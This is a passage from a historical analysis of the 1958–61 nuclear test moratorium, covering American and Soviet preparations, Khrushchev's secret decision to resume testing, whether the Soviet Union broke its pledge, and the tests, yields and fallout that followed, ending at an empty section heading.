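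Politics then became as much of an obstacle as money. In April 1961 Gerald Johnson of Livermore asked for cables, construction and instruments to make the Nevada site fully ready. On 2 May Starbird's successor, General Austin Betts, refused because the matter was too sensitive. That same day the head of the AEC's scientific advisory committee urged the Commission to bring underground tests to within a few days of firing. Betts replied that this would require major digging, and that if word got out, people might conclude the United States was not negotiating in good faith at Geneva. With less conspicuous work, the first shots could be fired within a few weeks.

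In June the AEC chose the less conspicuous work, approving limited planning and purchases and telling as few people as possible. Betts also told the commissioners that the seismic research programme provided cover for digging tunnels that the laboratories could use for weapons tests. In July Livermore asked to drop some of this cover. Betts refused, but added that his office had never attributed all of the digging to seismic research and did not intend to. He lifted the restrictions on 31 August, after the Soviet Union had announced that it would test, and asked for a first American test by 14 September.

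| Date | Type of test | Readiness, as target or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1958 | Nevada | 90 days |
| Autumn 1958 | Large series at Eniwetok | 9 months |
| August 1959 | Large series at Eniwetok | About 12 months |
| December 1959 | A few Los Alamos safety shots in Nevada | 3 months; no estimate for larger shots |
| January 1961 | About six priority underground shots | 3 to 6 months |
| May 1961 | First underground weapons test | About 10 weeks; others up to a year |
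| September 1961 | Small atmospheric shots in Nevada | Weeks |
| September 1961 | Large atmospheric shots in the Pacific | At least 3 months |

The Soviet government did not have to make this choice between readiness and appearances, because it had been preparing its autumn series in secret. John Foster, who directed Livermore in 1961, wrote in the foreword to Ogle's book that the Soviets could prepare elaborate tests secretly while the United States was "severely self-constrained". Foster had a stake in this claim, having spent that summer arguing against the constraint, but the refusals he received support his account.

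Britain depended on the United States. Moore writes in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that the two governments agreed after the Soviet resumption that Britain would test underground in Nevada and the United States would use the British site at Christmas Island. He finds that the British government was very reluctant to resume testing, and that neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it. The government that ran the trials at Maralinga was evidently in no hurry to return to full testing.

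### Did the permitted work honour the pause?

A defender of the American experiments can point out that the largest released nuclear energy equivalent to less than half a pound of TNT, some 6,000 times less than the Hamilton test. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the experiments could contribute essentially nothing to the design of the new types of weapon that both sides were then developing. The president personally approved them to address a safety problem that endangered the people handling the weapons and anyone living near an airfield, and he had said publicly that laboratory work would continue. The United States was also letting its proving grounds decay, which a government using the pause as cover for testing would be unlikely to do.

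The other parties to the moratorium had no say in the yield limit for American hydronuclear experiments and could not check whether the laboratories kept to it. The United States set the limit at one pound in 1959 and, if the usual account is right, raised it to one ton less than two years later, without telling the Soviet Union either time. The experiments also kept a testing team in practice. *Hydronuclear Testing or a Comprehensive Test Ban?*, a 1990s NRDC paper, adds that such experiments help to assess new designs as well as the safety of old ones, so a rival who learned of them could not have been sure of their purpose.

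Planning for new tests also eroded the pause. *For British eyes only*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence ministry, said his government had not appreciated how American and Soviet experts were using the time to plan their largest test programmes. Ogle's history shows, however, that American planning was often confused and short of money. No declaration forbade planning, and nobody had asked either superpower's weapons scientists to behave as though testing had ended for good.

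The defender has the better case on the wording of the promises, at least up to the one-pound limit. Eisenhower had openly exempted laboratory work, and nobody could reasonably mistake a yield of a thousandth of a pound for a weapons test. The one-ton limit is much harder to reconcile with a promise not to test, however the laboratories used it. Secrecy also somewhat weakened the case for even the small experiments. If they had come to light in 1960, the Soviet government could have called them tests and claimed that it was no longer bound by its own promise. Washington would then have had to defend a definition of testing that it had never shown to anyone.

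The question of which experiments a test ban should permit came up again in the late 1970s, when the same three governments negotiated over a complete ban. The Carter administration argued about it at length and settled on a limit of 100 pounds. Most of the officials involved did not know that the laboratories had previously worked under a one-pound limit. In the 1990s the American government preferred to leave "test" undefined in the treaty and, according to NRDC, would interpret the treaty as permitting hydronuclear experiments if any other country conducted one. NRDC objected that one state's experiments would encourage others to follow and make the ban harder to verify.

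## Why did the Soviet Union resume in 1961, and did it break its word?

The Soviet leadership had decided by 5 July 1961 to resume testing, eight weeks before it announced the decision. Its designers wanted to try out new weapons, and Khrushchev expected the tests to put pressure on the West over Berlin. By resuming, the Soviet government broke its public pledge of August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers tested first. There was no agreement to break, and four French tests since February 1960 allowed it to argue that the pledge had already lapsed.

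### A decision taken in secret

On 5 July 1961 Khrushchev told Chen Yi, a Chinese deputy premier stopping in Moscow on his way home from a conference in Geneva, that the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, had decided to test nuclear weapons. According to the Soviet minutes, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961), the scientists had not yet given a date, but Khrushchev expected to be ready in a month and a half or two months. He said the government would announce the tests beforehand, explain its motives and "cast the responsibility on the imperialists". He expected a wave of discontent and asked Chen to keep the plan strictly secret.

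Khrushchev gave two reasons for resuming tests. The first was that they would be "a good means of pressure on the West" over Germany. He planned to sign a peace treaty with communist East Germany by the end of the year, which in his view would end the occupation rights that kept American, British and French garrisons in West Berlin, an enclave inside East Germany. The second reason was to develop a better bomb, which would be one and a half times as powerful for the same weight, or light enough for a missile to carry it several thousand kilometres further.

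Khrushchev had a motive to sound tough with Chen, whose government thought him too soft on the West, so he may have exaggerated how much he wanted a confrontation. He had no evident motive to invent the decision to resume testing, and his forecast was accurate, since the first test took place 58 days later.

On 10 July Khrushchev called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them to prepare to resume testing. The decision was not open to discussion, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, a biographical account that draws on the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Sakharov objected anyway, in a note he passed to Khrushchev during the meeting. He argued that ending the moratorium would help the United States improve its weapons, and asked whether it would not do "irreparable harm" to the test-ban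 talks and to disarmament.

Khrushchev answered at dinner, in front of everyone, for half an hour or more. He said that the Soviet Union could not hold fewer tests than the United States, and that it had to act from a position of strength because its opponents understood nothing else. He told Sakharov to build and test bombs and "leave politics to us". As Sakharov remembered it, Khrushchev never dealt with the argument that the Americans might gain more from renewed testing, although his own position depended on whether they would. Sakharov wrote this down many years later, but the Chen minutes support him on the main point, which is that the Presidium had already decided by the time Khrushchev met the scientists.

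Sakharov obeyed, and under his direction the laboratory built a device with a full yield of more than 100 megatons. He decided to test it at half strength to reduce the fallout. In 1958 he had calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill up to 10,000 people over the next 5,000 years, so by that estimate the reduction spared as many as half a million people. A bomber dropped the device over Novaya Zemlya on 30 October, sixteen weeks after the Kremlin meeting. The minister in charge of the weapons programme watched from a distant aircraft and telegraphed the news to Khrushchev at the Kremlin, where a Communist Party congress was in session (Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, Cold War International History Project Bulletin, 1994).

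Preparations at the Soviet test sites began before the scientists started theirs. American intelligence agencies believed that the Soviets had been preparing the sites for many months in case they decided to test, and Herbert Scoville of the CIA later dated the start of the logistical work to the spring. If both estimates are right, the Soviet government began preparing before it committed itself to testing. No declaration from 1958 to 1960 forbade such preparations, and in the same months American crews were digging tunnels in Nevada under cover of seismic research.

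### What Khrushchev told McCloy

On 26 July, three weeks after telling Chen about the decision, Khrushchev received John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. The Soviet minutes are in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). McCloy said that Americans did not know whether the Soviet Union was testing, and that he was looking for a way for each country to convince the other that it was not. He said the United States could show Soviet visitors its test ranges, but he doubted this would help, since the visitors might say that the Americans had begun preparing a test the day after the visit. He suggested a gentlemen's agreement not to test in the atmosphere, and said he did not expect any country to resume atmospheric testing.

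Khrushchev replied that "our conscience is clear". He said the Soviet Union was holding no secret tests, could not have kept them secret, and would do nothing to undermine trust in its name. He was under strong pressure to test, he said, because designers had accumulated many inventions they wanted to try, and Western threats over Berlin were strengthening their case. "I have been able to counter this for the time being", he said. If the West kept threatening war, defending his country would matter more to him than public opinion, but he called that "a question of the future".

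Khrushchev's denial of secret tests was probably true, since later evidence shows none. But his claim to be resisting pressure to resume testing was false, because the Presidium had already decided. McCloy, like most of Kennedy's advisers that summer, was mainly worried about hidden explosions. The denial addressed that worry but gave him no warning of the open tests that would begin five weeks later. Even with a perfect detection network, the United States could have confirmed that the Soviet Union was not testing in July but could not have known what it would do in September.

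McCloy evidently did not take Khrushchev's remarks about the designers and Berlin as a warning, since on 8 August he advised Kennedy to put off American tests until 1962.

### The announcement and the warning

The Soviet news agency Tass broadcast the decision at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, or 2 a.m. on the 31st in Moscow. Muscovites heard the full text on the radio that morning. Time's *Russia* reported that the statement opened by accusing the United States and its allies of fanning the arms race and preparing "a new world holocaust". Khrushchev had told Chen in advance that he would do this.

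According to an editorial note by the Office of the Historian, Washington learned of the announcement in advance through intelligence channels, and officials began drafting a reply. The White House released the reply at about 9 p.m., and in it Kennedy recalled Arthur Dean, his chief negotiator, from Geneva. The note does not give a time for the intelligence, but the telephone calls it cites all took place that evening, so the warning probably came only hours before the announcement.

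The first device, with a yield of about 16 kilotons, exploded over the Semipalatinsk range in Kazakhstan on 1 September, less than two days after the broadcast. The Soviet pledge had not required any notice, so the broadcast gave more warning than Moscow had promised. But the warning was of little use to the United States, which needed about two weeks to fire even a small underground shot.

### Which motive mattered most?

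Khrushchev explained the decision differently to different people.

| Date in 1961 | Audience | Reasons he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Chen Yi, in secret | Pressure on the West over Germany; a stronger or lighter bomb |
| 10 July | Soviet weapons scientists | The Soviet Union cannot test less than the United States; policy must rest on strength |
| 26 July | McCloy | Implies that he has not decided; designers want tests, and Western threats over Berlin help their case |
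| 7 September | Nehru | French tests; inspection as espionage; fewer Soviet tests than Western ones; a route to a 100-megaton bomb |
| 9 September | The public | Western threats of war over the German peace treaty |

Khrushchev's conversation with Chen deserves the most weight, because it came first and he did not need to justify the tests to a government that welcomed them. His public reasons call for more caution, because he told Chen that he was about to announce an increase in defence spending as a response to Kennedy's speech, although "in reality" the increase had come before it.

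The demand for tests from designers and soldiers was real. Khrushchev told McCloy about the pressure from his designers. SNIE 11-11-61, the American intelligence estimate of 7 September on the Soviet resumption, noted that he had also spoken of pressure from military leaders. It judged that missile defence was probably the most urgent technical need. The test series partly supports this judgement. On 6 September and 6 October, Soviet crews launched devices on rockets and exploded them about 23 and 41 kilometres up, probably to see how such explosions might affect incoming missiles or the radars that tracked them. Most of the other shots served to develop or prove weapons for Soviet missiles and bombers, which fits what Khrushchev had told Chen about yield and weight.

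Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff had pointed out that the designers' list of things to test grew longer with every month of the pause. This growing technical demand does not explain why the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 rather than a year earlier or later.

Berlin better explains the timing. Khrushchev wanted a German peace treaty by the end of the year, and tests could add to the pressure only if they came before then. The American agencies also stressed Berlin, but they had the sequence wrong. They thought the Soviets had first tried milder gestures, including a display of new aircraft, a halt to troop reductions and a larger defence budget, and had decided to test, "probably in late July", after these failed to move the West.

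The Chen minutes rule this out. On 5 July, when the Presidium had already approved the tests, Khrushchev said he would announce the budget increase and the halt to troop reductions three days later. Testing was therefore part of the same campaign from the start, not a step he took because milder measures had failed. The decision also came before Kennedy's televised speech of 25 July, which announced a military build-up and which Khrushchev later treated as a mobilisation against him. Western newspapers were already writing about such measures at the beginning of July, but most of the Western response to his treaty plan came after the decision, so it cannot have been the main cause.

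The Soviet practice of testing in the autumn complicates the argument that the Berlin crisis explains the resumption. The big Arctic series of 1958 ran from the end of September to late October, so a government that wanted large tests in 1961 would probably have chosen September even without a crisis. Khrushchev also had a party congress in October, for which he told Chen he might "come up with something". But he connected the tests with Germany when he spoke to Chen, and did not mention the season.

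The decision may have been easier for Khrushchev because he believed the United States would soon test. He told McCloy that at the Vienna summit in June he had told Kennedy the Soviet Union would follow if the Americans began. When his scientists asked for tests to develop a 100-megaton bomb, he answered that the Americans might start first and "thereby help us". He had grounds for this belief, as American officials were discussing a resumption in June, according to notes on the Atomic Energy Commission's minutes published by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation. One official wanted the country to be ready before disarmament talks opened on 31 July, but the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, said this would be extremely difficult. On 22 June the AEC learned that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wanted a paper on resuming tests, but other ICAAD notes show that the commissioners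 hardly discussed the subject for the rest of the summer.

This belief, though, gave Khrushchev a reason to wait. If the Americans tested first, they would take the blame and release him from his pledge. On 8 August Kennedy was leaning towards testing fairly soon, so Khrushchev might have had to wait only a few months. The agencies suggested that by July or August the Soviet leaders had given up hoping that the Americans would go first. But the Presidium had decided by early July, when American intentions were still open. More likely, the leaders were unwilling to let Washington set the date.

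The deadlock at Geneva was mostly due to Soviet policy. In *Nuclear Test* (1961), Menzies, the Australian prime minister, recalled Khrushchev telling him in October 1960 that suspending tests was becoming less important. When the talks resumed in March 1961, the Soviet delegation withdrew its agreement to a single neutral administrator for the control system. It demanded a "troika" instead, with one administrator each from the Soviet bloc, the West and the neutral countries, who would all have to agree. In June Moscow proposed merging the test-ban talks into negotiations on general disarmament. Khrushchev explained to Chen that a test ban on its own would let the West put monitoring posts in the Soviet Union and gather intelligence there.

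The West went on offering concessions after the Presidium had decided to resume testing. On 28 August the American and British negotiators offered to review the moratorium on small underground tests before it ended. On 30 August they proposed an administrator whom a simple majority could dismiss, and inspection teams with half their members from uncommitted countries. The Soviet Union announced its decision the same day. The CIA estimate suggested that these proposals, and a conference of non-aligned states that opened in Belgrade two days later, might have hastened the announcement. They may have affected the exact day, but Khrushchev had predicted in early July that the tests would be ready between about 20 August and 5 September, so diplomacy can have moved the date by only a week or two.

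Historians still disagree about whether Berlin or the demands of the armed forces and the designers mattered more. The Soviet records suggest that each explains a different part of the decision. The designers had made testing attractive, and the Berlin campaign gave Khrushchev a reason to accept the blame for going first. He knew that resuming had drawbacks, and on 6 September he admitted to Nehru that the tests had made Kennedy's position harder, because an American president who now sought a compromise would look intimidated (*Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, 1961, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

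### France outside the pause

France had made no promise to stop testing and took no part in the Geneva talks. It exploded its first device in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and by the usual account it tested there three more times, on 1 April and 27 December 1960 and 25 April 1961. The first test yielded about 70 kilotons and the others no more than a few kilotons each.

France's tests were militarily minor, but France belonged to NATO. On 15 May 1961 the Soviet Union warned at Geneva that it would resume testing if France continued. In July Khrushchev told McCloy that President Charles de Gaulle was testing "in your interests". McCloy answered that Washington gave de Gaulle no information on nuclear weapons, which had soured relations with him, and that de Gaulle did not share his test results either. Khrushchev said he had no right to express disbelief but could doubt.

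McCloy could not remove that doubt, and the Americans had no authority over the French programme. If the Soviet pledge covered France, French testing could release Moscow from it whatever the Americans and the British did, and France had promised nothing. Khrushchev also told Nehru on 7 September that other countries would follow the French example, and that the existing nuclear powers would have no convincing answer when they did (*Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India*, 1961, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

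The French tests are a serious argument that a pause among three countries is weak, but there is little sign that they drove the Soviet decision. The Soviet Union did not test for more than eighteen months after the first French explosion. Khrushchev did not mention the French tests when he gave Chen Yi his reasons in July, and he emphasized them only when he had to defend the decision to a critic. According to a chronology published by ICAAD, Charles Stelle, the acting head of the American delegation, pointed out at Geneva on 9 September that France had not tested since the Soviet warning of 15 May. That warning had made further French tests the condition for resuming, so the Soviet Union resumed without its own condition being met.

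The Soviet Union's complaint about France had also won it friends in Africa, where many people opposed the Sahara tests. Some of them now felt betrayed. Lawrence Borha, the leader of Nigeria's Trade Union Congress, recalled in Time that Russia had professed solidarity with the campaign against the French explosions, and asked what to make of its decision to test again.

### Did Moscow break its promise?

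Menzies made the case against the Soviet Union in the Australian parliament on 13 September. In August 1959 Moscow had made what he called a solemn promise not to be the first to resume testing, and it had now done so. He argued that several explosions within a week must have taken long preparation, so Soviet participation in the Geneva talks had been a sham for some time. The Chen minutes support him for at least the last eight weeks, when Soviet diplomats kept negotiating over a moratorium that the Presidium had already decided to end.

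The strongest evidence for a breach is the wording of the 1959 pledge, which left the Soviet government free to test "only in the case of resumption" by the Western powers. Neither the United States nor Britain had held a full nuclear test since 1958. On 9 September, Khrushchev publicly claimed that Western threats of war had forced him to resume "with an aching heart", according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. Even if he was right about the threats, they did not release him from the pledge, because it contained no exception for an international crisis.

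The Soviet pledge depended on whether the Western powers tested, not on whether they reserved the right to. Eisenhower's statement of 29 December 1959, which declared the United States free to test after the end of that year, therefore did not release the Soviet Union from its promise. A defender of the Soviet Union could fairly complain that the arrangement had become unequal, since one side remained bound after the other had released itself. But by the usual account Khrushchev renewed the pledge in January 1960, about two weeks after Eisenhower's statement, so he knew about the American reservation when he repeated his promise.

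The argument from France is better, because the pledge referred to "the Western Powers" without naming them, and France was plainly one. Three points count against it:

- The pledge spoke of Western powers that might "resume" tests. In August 1959 France had never held one, so it had nothing to resume.
- The same Soviet statement went on to discuss an agreement with the American and British governments, which suggests that the drafters had those two in mind.
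- Moscow never announced that the French tests had released it. In May 1961, after all four of them, it warned that it would resume if France continued, which implies that it still considered itself bound.

A government released from a promise may still choose to keep it for a while, as Eisenhower did in November 1958 after the late Soviet tests. But he said publicly that the United States was no longer bound. The Soviet government made no such statement before August 1961, and on 26 July Khrushchev was still presenting himself to McCloy as the man holding back the tests.

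The secret American hydronuclear experiments might have given Moscow another argument, but Moscow did not use it, probably because it did not know about the experiments.

The texts therefore support the charge that the Soviet Union broke its word, though they do not show that it violated an agreement. The United States and Britain had not made their own promises in exchange for the Soviet one. Washington had also refused since December 1959 to commit itself to a long pause, so it was not entitled to count on one. But the Soviet government had publicly said that it would not be the first to resume testing, and it did so five weeks after its leader assured an American envoy that he was resisting the pressure to test.

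### Can a public promise bind a state in law?

In 1961 it was uncertain whether a declaration like the Soviet one was legally binding. The International Court of Justice addressed the question in 1974, in the *Nuclear Tests* cases, which Australia and New Zealand had brought to stop French atmospheric tests in the Pacific. Earlier that year, while the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the summer's test series would be the last in the atmosphere.

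The Court held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration, in any form, if it intends to be bound. No other state has to accept the promise or give anything in return, and the state cannot later withdraw it as it pleases. The Court cautioned that not every public statement creates an obligation, and that courts should read statements limiting a state's own freedom of action narrowly. It found that France had bound itself, so Australia and New Zealand no longer had a dispute for the Court to decide. Six of the fifteen judges dissented.

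Under this rule, the Soviet pledge of August 1959 looks more like a binding promise than most other statements of the moratorium. It was public, recorded a formal government decision, and specified the one event that would end it. It is less certain that the Soviet government intended to be bound. According to Menzies's chronology, Khrushchev said in the same month that his government was "ready to accept" the most solemn obligation not to test first, which could mean that it was offering to undertake one later. Reading the pledge narrowly would also help Moscow, because it would mean reading "Western Powers" broadly, so that more events would release Moscow from its promise. The legal case for a breach is therefore weaker than the political one, and a court would also have had to decide whether a rule announced in 1974 already applied in 1961.

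Under the same rule, the United States would only have had to announce a test before holding it, and Britain would have had to refrain from testing only while useful discussions continued at Geneva.

Opponents of arms control later cited the 1961 resumption as evidence that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. In October 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance over the previous twenty-five years by the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of outside advisers. By the usual account, the committee listed the resumption among the Soviet breaches, alongside alleged treaty violations. Reagan noted in his covering letter that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the committee's methods or conclusions.

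Critics replied that there had been no agreement to violate, since Eisenhower had ended the American commitment himself, and that France had been testing. They were right that the committee should not have put a unilateral pledge in the same category as a ratified treaty. A treaty would have set out who was bound, what counted as a test and how a party could withdraw, but in 1961 each government had decided these things for itself. The critics went too far, though, if they meant that Moscow had kept its promises. Khrushchev repeated his pledge after Eisenhower's statement, so the statement did not cancel it, and the French tests fit the pledge's wording poorly.

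## What did the collapse cost, and what did governments conclude?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted about 246 nuclear tests between 1 September 1961 and the end of 1962. American experts judged that the Soviet tests had improved Soviet weapons without putting the Soviet Union ahead. The Kennedy administration still concluded that it must never accept another uninspected moratorium. The treaty it signed in 1963 also had no inspectors, but it banned only tests that each side could hope to detect from outside the other's territory.

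### How Washington replied

Kennedy did not claim an urgent military need to answer the Soviet tests. On 31 August, Kennedy's *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (1961) called American weapons "wholly adequate" for the country's defence. His first reply was an offer, made with Macmillan on 3 September in the *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* (Kennedy, 1961). Under its terms, the three governments would immediately stop all atmospheric tests that produced fallout, and the United States and Britain would rely on their existing means of detection. Khrushchev had until 9 September to accept.

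The Soviet Union kept testing, and Kennedy did not wait for the deadline. On 5 September he ordered tests "in the laboratory and underground, with no fallout" (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). He gave Macmillan a political reason, saying the gravest danger was that the West might seem less determined than Khrushchev (Kennedy and Rusk, 1961, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). Macmillan said he understood, but asked Kennedy not to resume atmospheric tests without full consultation. Khrushchev rejected the joint offer on 9 September.

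The first American test, a low-yield underground shot in Nevada, followed on 15 September. The White House announced that it had produced no fallout, but some gas had escaped through fissures, as Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, noted in a memorandum that autumn.

| Date | Event | Days after 1 September 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 1961 | Kennedy and Macmillan offer an atmospheric ban | 2 |
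| 5 September 1961 | Kennedy orders underground tests | 4 |
| 15 September 1961 | First American underground test | 14 |
| 30 October 1961 | Soviet test of about 50 megatons | 59 |
| 2 November 1961 | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 62 |
| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy authorises an atmospheric series | 182 |
| 25 April 1962 | First American atmospheric test | 236 |

The United States could test underground within two weeks partly because crews had been digging in Nevada before the pause ended. An atmospheric test took almost eight months. Some of that delay came from Kennedy's hesitation, as he waited two months to announce preparations and reserved his final decision until March. But the first shot still came 174 days after the announcement. According to documents published by the Office of the Historian, officials expected political difficulties over Eniwetok, the old Pacific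 proving ground, and needed British consent to use Christmas Island.

### Tests, megatons and fallout

The yearly totals below come from the Arms Control Association. France, which had never joined the pause, also held a few tests in the same two years.

| Country | 1961 | 1962 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 59 | 79 | 138 |
| United States | 10 | 96 | 106 |
| Britain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

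American intelligence counted fewer Soviet tests at the time. The Office of the Historian's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee* (1963) gives 44 for 1961 and 66 for August to December 1962, which together fall 28, or a fifth, short of the later total. Different counting rules may explain part of the gap, and the American figure for 1962 leaves out any tests before August. Even so, American stations probably missed a fair number of small explosions while the Soviet Union was testing openly, which lends some support to the officials who had doubted that the stations would detect a secret test.

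The total yield is harder to establish. A panel of weapons scientists under Hans Bethe analysed debris from the Soviet tests. *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group* (Bethe, Foster and colleagues, 1962) put the 30 October test at 58 megatons and another at 25, and listed yields for most of a dozen smaller thermonuclear tests. With a modest allowance for the unlisted yields, these add up to roughly 120 megatons for 1961. By early October 1962 the panel had counted another 130 megatons for that year (Office of the Historian, *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group Meeting*, 1962). Four large tests in late December added about 35 megatons.

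The sum is about 285 megatons, excluding the tests held between early October and late December 1962. But Johnston's Archive's *Chronological Listing of Above Ground Nuclear Detonations* gives a total of only 281.6 megatons for all Soviet above-ground tests from 1949 to 1962. The American estimates were therefore probably too high, as they were for the largest test, which Russian sources put at 50 megatons. The usual figures are about 220 megatons for the Soviet tests of the two years and about 38 for the American Pacific series of 1962.

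In his March 1962 address, Kennedy predicted that the American series would have about one percent of the effect of natural background radiation. If fallout were proportional to yield, the Soviet tests would have had nearly six times as much effect as the American series. That fits reasonably well with the usual account, in which average worldwide exposure peaked in 1963 at around a twentieth of natural background. But proportionality is only a rough guide, because fallout also depends on a weapon's design and how high it explodes.

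A small added dose spread over the whole population can still do harm. Sakharov estimated up to 10,000 eventual deaths per megaton, and at that rate the tests of 1961 and 1962 would cause up to 2.6 million deaths. No one could check this figure against medical records, and it depends on the disputed assumption that harm is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses.

But for about 34 months, as far as the published lists show, none of the three powers exploded a nuclear weapon. Whether the pause prevented tests or only postponed them depends on how many there would have been without it. The three averaged 59 tests a year from November 1958 to the end of 1962, including the pause. The Arms Control Association counts 55 tests in 1957 and 116 in 1958, when all three rushed to test before the pause. If 1957 was a normal year, the tests that followed the pause more than made up for those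 it had prevented. If testing would otherwise have continued at the 1958 rate, the pause led to fewer tests over this period, but the coming halt had itself raised that rate considerably.

The pause probably also did little to reduce the total explosive yield of testing, beyond delaying it, because the Soviet tests that followed were so large. The Soviet Union might have held those tests sooner without the pause. In that case the pause did not cause them, but its benefit was still mainly a delay in the fallout.

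### Did the Soviet Union gain an advantage?

The Soviet Union could not have gained much in the short run, because designers need time to turn test data into weapons. On 7 September 1961, the CIA judged it very unlikely that new designs could become operational weapons within the next few months.

By mid-October, the Soviet Union had conducted 24 tests, and Kennedy's senior advisers met to discuss their significance. Herbert Scoville of the CIA reported that nothing so far was beyond American capabilities, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said that the United States would still have the advantage if atmospheric testing stopped that day. His assistant secretary, Paul Nitze, feared that the Soviets might increase their military capabilities by a factor of three to five over the United States. Scoville and the CIA's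 director, Allen Dulles, disagreed on technical grounds.

The analysts became more impressed as they studied the later tests. On 22 November Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that the Soviets had caught up in some aspects of thermonuclear technology and had perhaps moved ahead. Bethe's panel reported in January that the tests showed "highly sophisticated" technology, but that the Soviets would need more tests to match American designs at low weights. In the press, Time's *The Atom the Grimmest Meeting* went further. It said that the evidence of giant Soviet strides was overwhelming, and that the United States might be mastered by the force it had unleashed unless it moved fast.

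Kennedy gave the public a more careful account in a televised address on 2 March 1962, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said that the autumn tests had not in themselves given the Soviet Union superiority, but had given it data to build on for two or three years. Another Soviet series, he said, might prove dangerous if the West made no progress. He also said that the Soviet Union had now held 30 tests of about a megaton or more, 14 of them that autumn, while the United States had held 20. By these figures, the United States had led by 20 to 16 when the pause began.

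The second Soviet series, which opened in August 1962, did not produce the decisive gain that Kennedy had warned of. In February 1963 the committee reviewing the results for the government found some progress in weapons below a megaton, but nothing of major military significance. In August it reported on the fission weapons, which get their energy from splitting atoms and were mostly small. The Office of the Historian's *Addendum to December 20, 1962, Report of the NSAM 205 Committee* (1963) records the same verdict. The most useful development was a family of very small, light weapons, but eight shots had used inefficient designs that hardly seemed worth developing, and five others were apparently failed or mock thermonuclear tests.

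By the usual account, the Soviet Union finished the period ahead in yield per unit of weight for very large weapons. The two sides were about equal between two and ten megatons, and the United States was clearly ahead below two. If American analysts overestimated Soviet yields, as the later figures suggest, they may also have overestimated the efficiency of the Soviet designs, though that depends on how accurately they estimated the weights.

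These assessments show that a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing was not enough to overturn the balance between two countries that already had large stockpiles and able designers. They do not show that the United States could safely have gone without tests of its own. It was also testing by 1962, and the Panofsky panel had warned that a country testing alone could gain superiority in three or four years.

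The pause had also changed what American designers worked on. In a letter to Kennedy of 29 November 1961, published by the Office of the Historian, Seaborg wrote that American designers had learned nearly all they could from the 1958 tests. Because testing seemed unlikely, they had concentrated on weapons they could trust without a test and neglected bold new concepts. He believed Soviet designers had expected atmospheric tests from the outset and had aimed at advances that required them.

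Seaborg's description of his own laboratories is credible because it was unflattering, but his account of the Soviet side is weaker. Bethe's panel thought that three of the Soviet shots between 1.5 and 5 megatons were probably proof tests of 1958 designs, and that a fourth closely resembled one. Soviet designers had certainly stored up new ideas, but part of the 1961 series finished work that the pause had interrupted.

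### Did the United States need to test in the atmosphere?

In the autumn of 1961 the Defense Department asked for permission to prepare atmospheric tests. Gilpatric (1961), in *Letter from Gilpatric to President Kennedy, October 9*, argued that only these tests could provide some urgently needed data. Underground tests could not show, for example, how missile bases and missiles in flight would withstand a nuclear attack. Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, answered that there were no "critical requirements" for atmospheric tests at that time.

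Wiesner went through the department's list. Of the five kinds of development test, only a trial of a complete anti-missile system had to take place in the atmosphere, and that system was years from being ready. The others could be done underground or in space at greater cost. Tests of how explosions affect radar, communications and missiles would be useful, but the Panofsky panel had found that no American military system critically needed the results. The panel had also concluded that testing only underground would not seriously limit the range of development tests, though it would make some harder and more expensive. Since there was no technical reason to hurry, Wiesner wanted Kennedy to weigh speed and economy against the political damage from fallout.

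Experience in Nevada weakened part of this argument. Seaborg wrote in November that crews were struggling to dig holes 36 inches wide and up to 2,000 feet deep, which cast doubt on using them for tests much above 20 kilotons. Contamination was making tunnels hard to reuse. After one shot, crews dug for almost two months to collect a proper sample. Testing in space would take two years and about $100 million to develop, and each shot would then cost about $20 million. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was not persuaded about the underground difficulties and wrote "Of course it can be done" in the margin.

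The laboratories and the Defense Department had proposed 49 shots. Seaborg's committee recommended 27 but admitted that it could not promise a great advance from any one of them. Bundy had taken this admission as a reason to hold no tests. According to a colonel who attended the White House staff meeting, Bundy had accepted by 1 December that the shots' cumulative effect was what mattered. Kennedy approved preparations for the 27 that day and asked for cuts in their number, duration and fallout. In March he told the public that the heads of the relevant departments and agencies had been unanimous, a group that did not include Wiesner, who was an adviser.

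Later events partly support both sides. The American high-altitude tests of 1962 added far more electrons than expected near the Van Allen belt, a zone of charged particles around the earth, so theory alone had not been enough to predict their effects. Kennedy wrote in *Letter from President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan, September 7* that this had led to a "drastic downward revision" of the yields planned for later high-altitude shots. But the Pacific series ended on 4 November 1962, and nine months later the United States signed away its right to test in the atmosphere. It probably would not have done so if such tests had been as essential to future progress as Seaborg claimed.

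### The case against another moratorium

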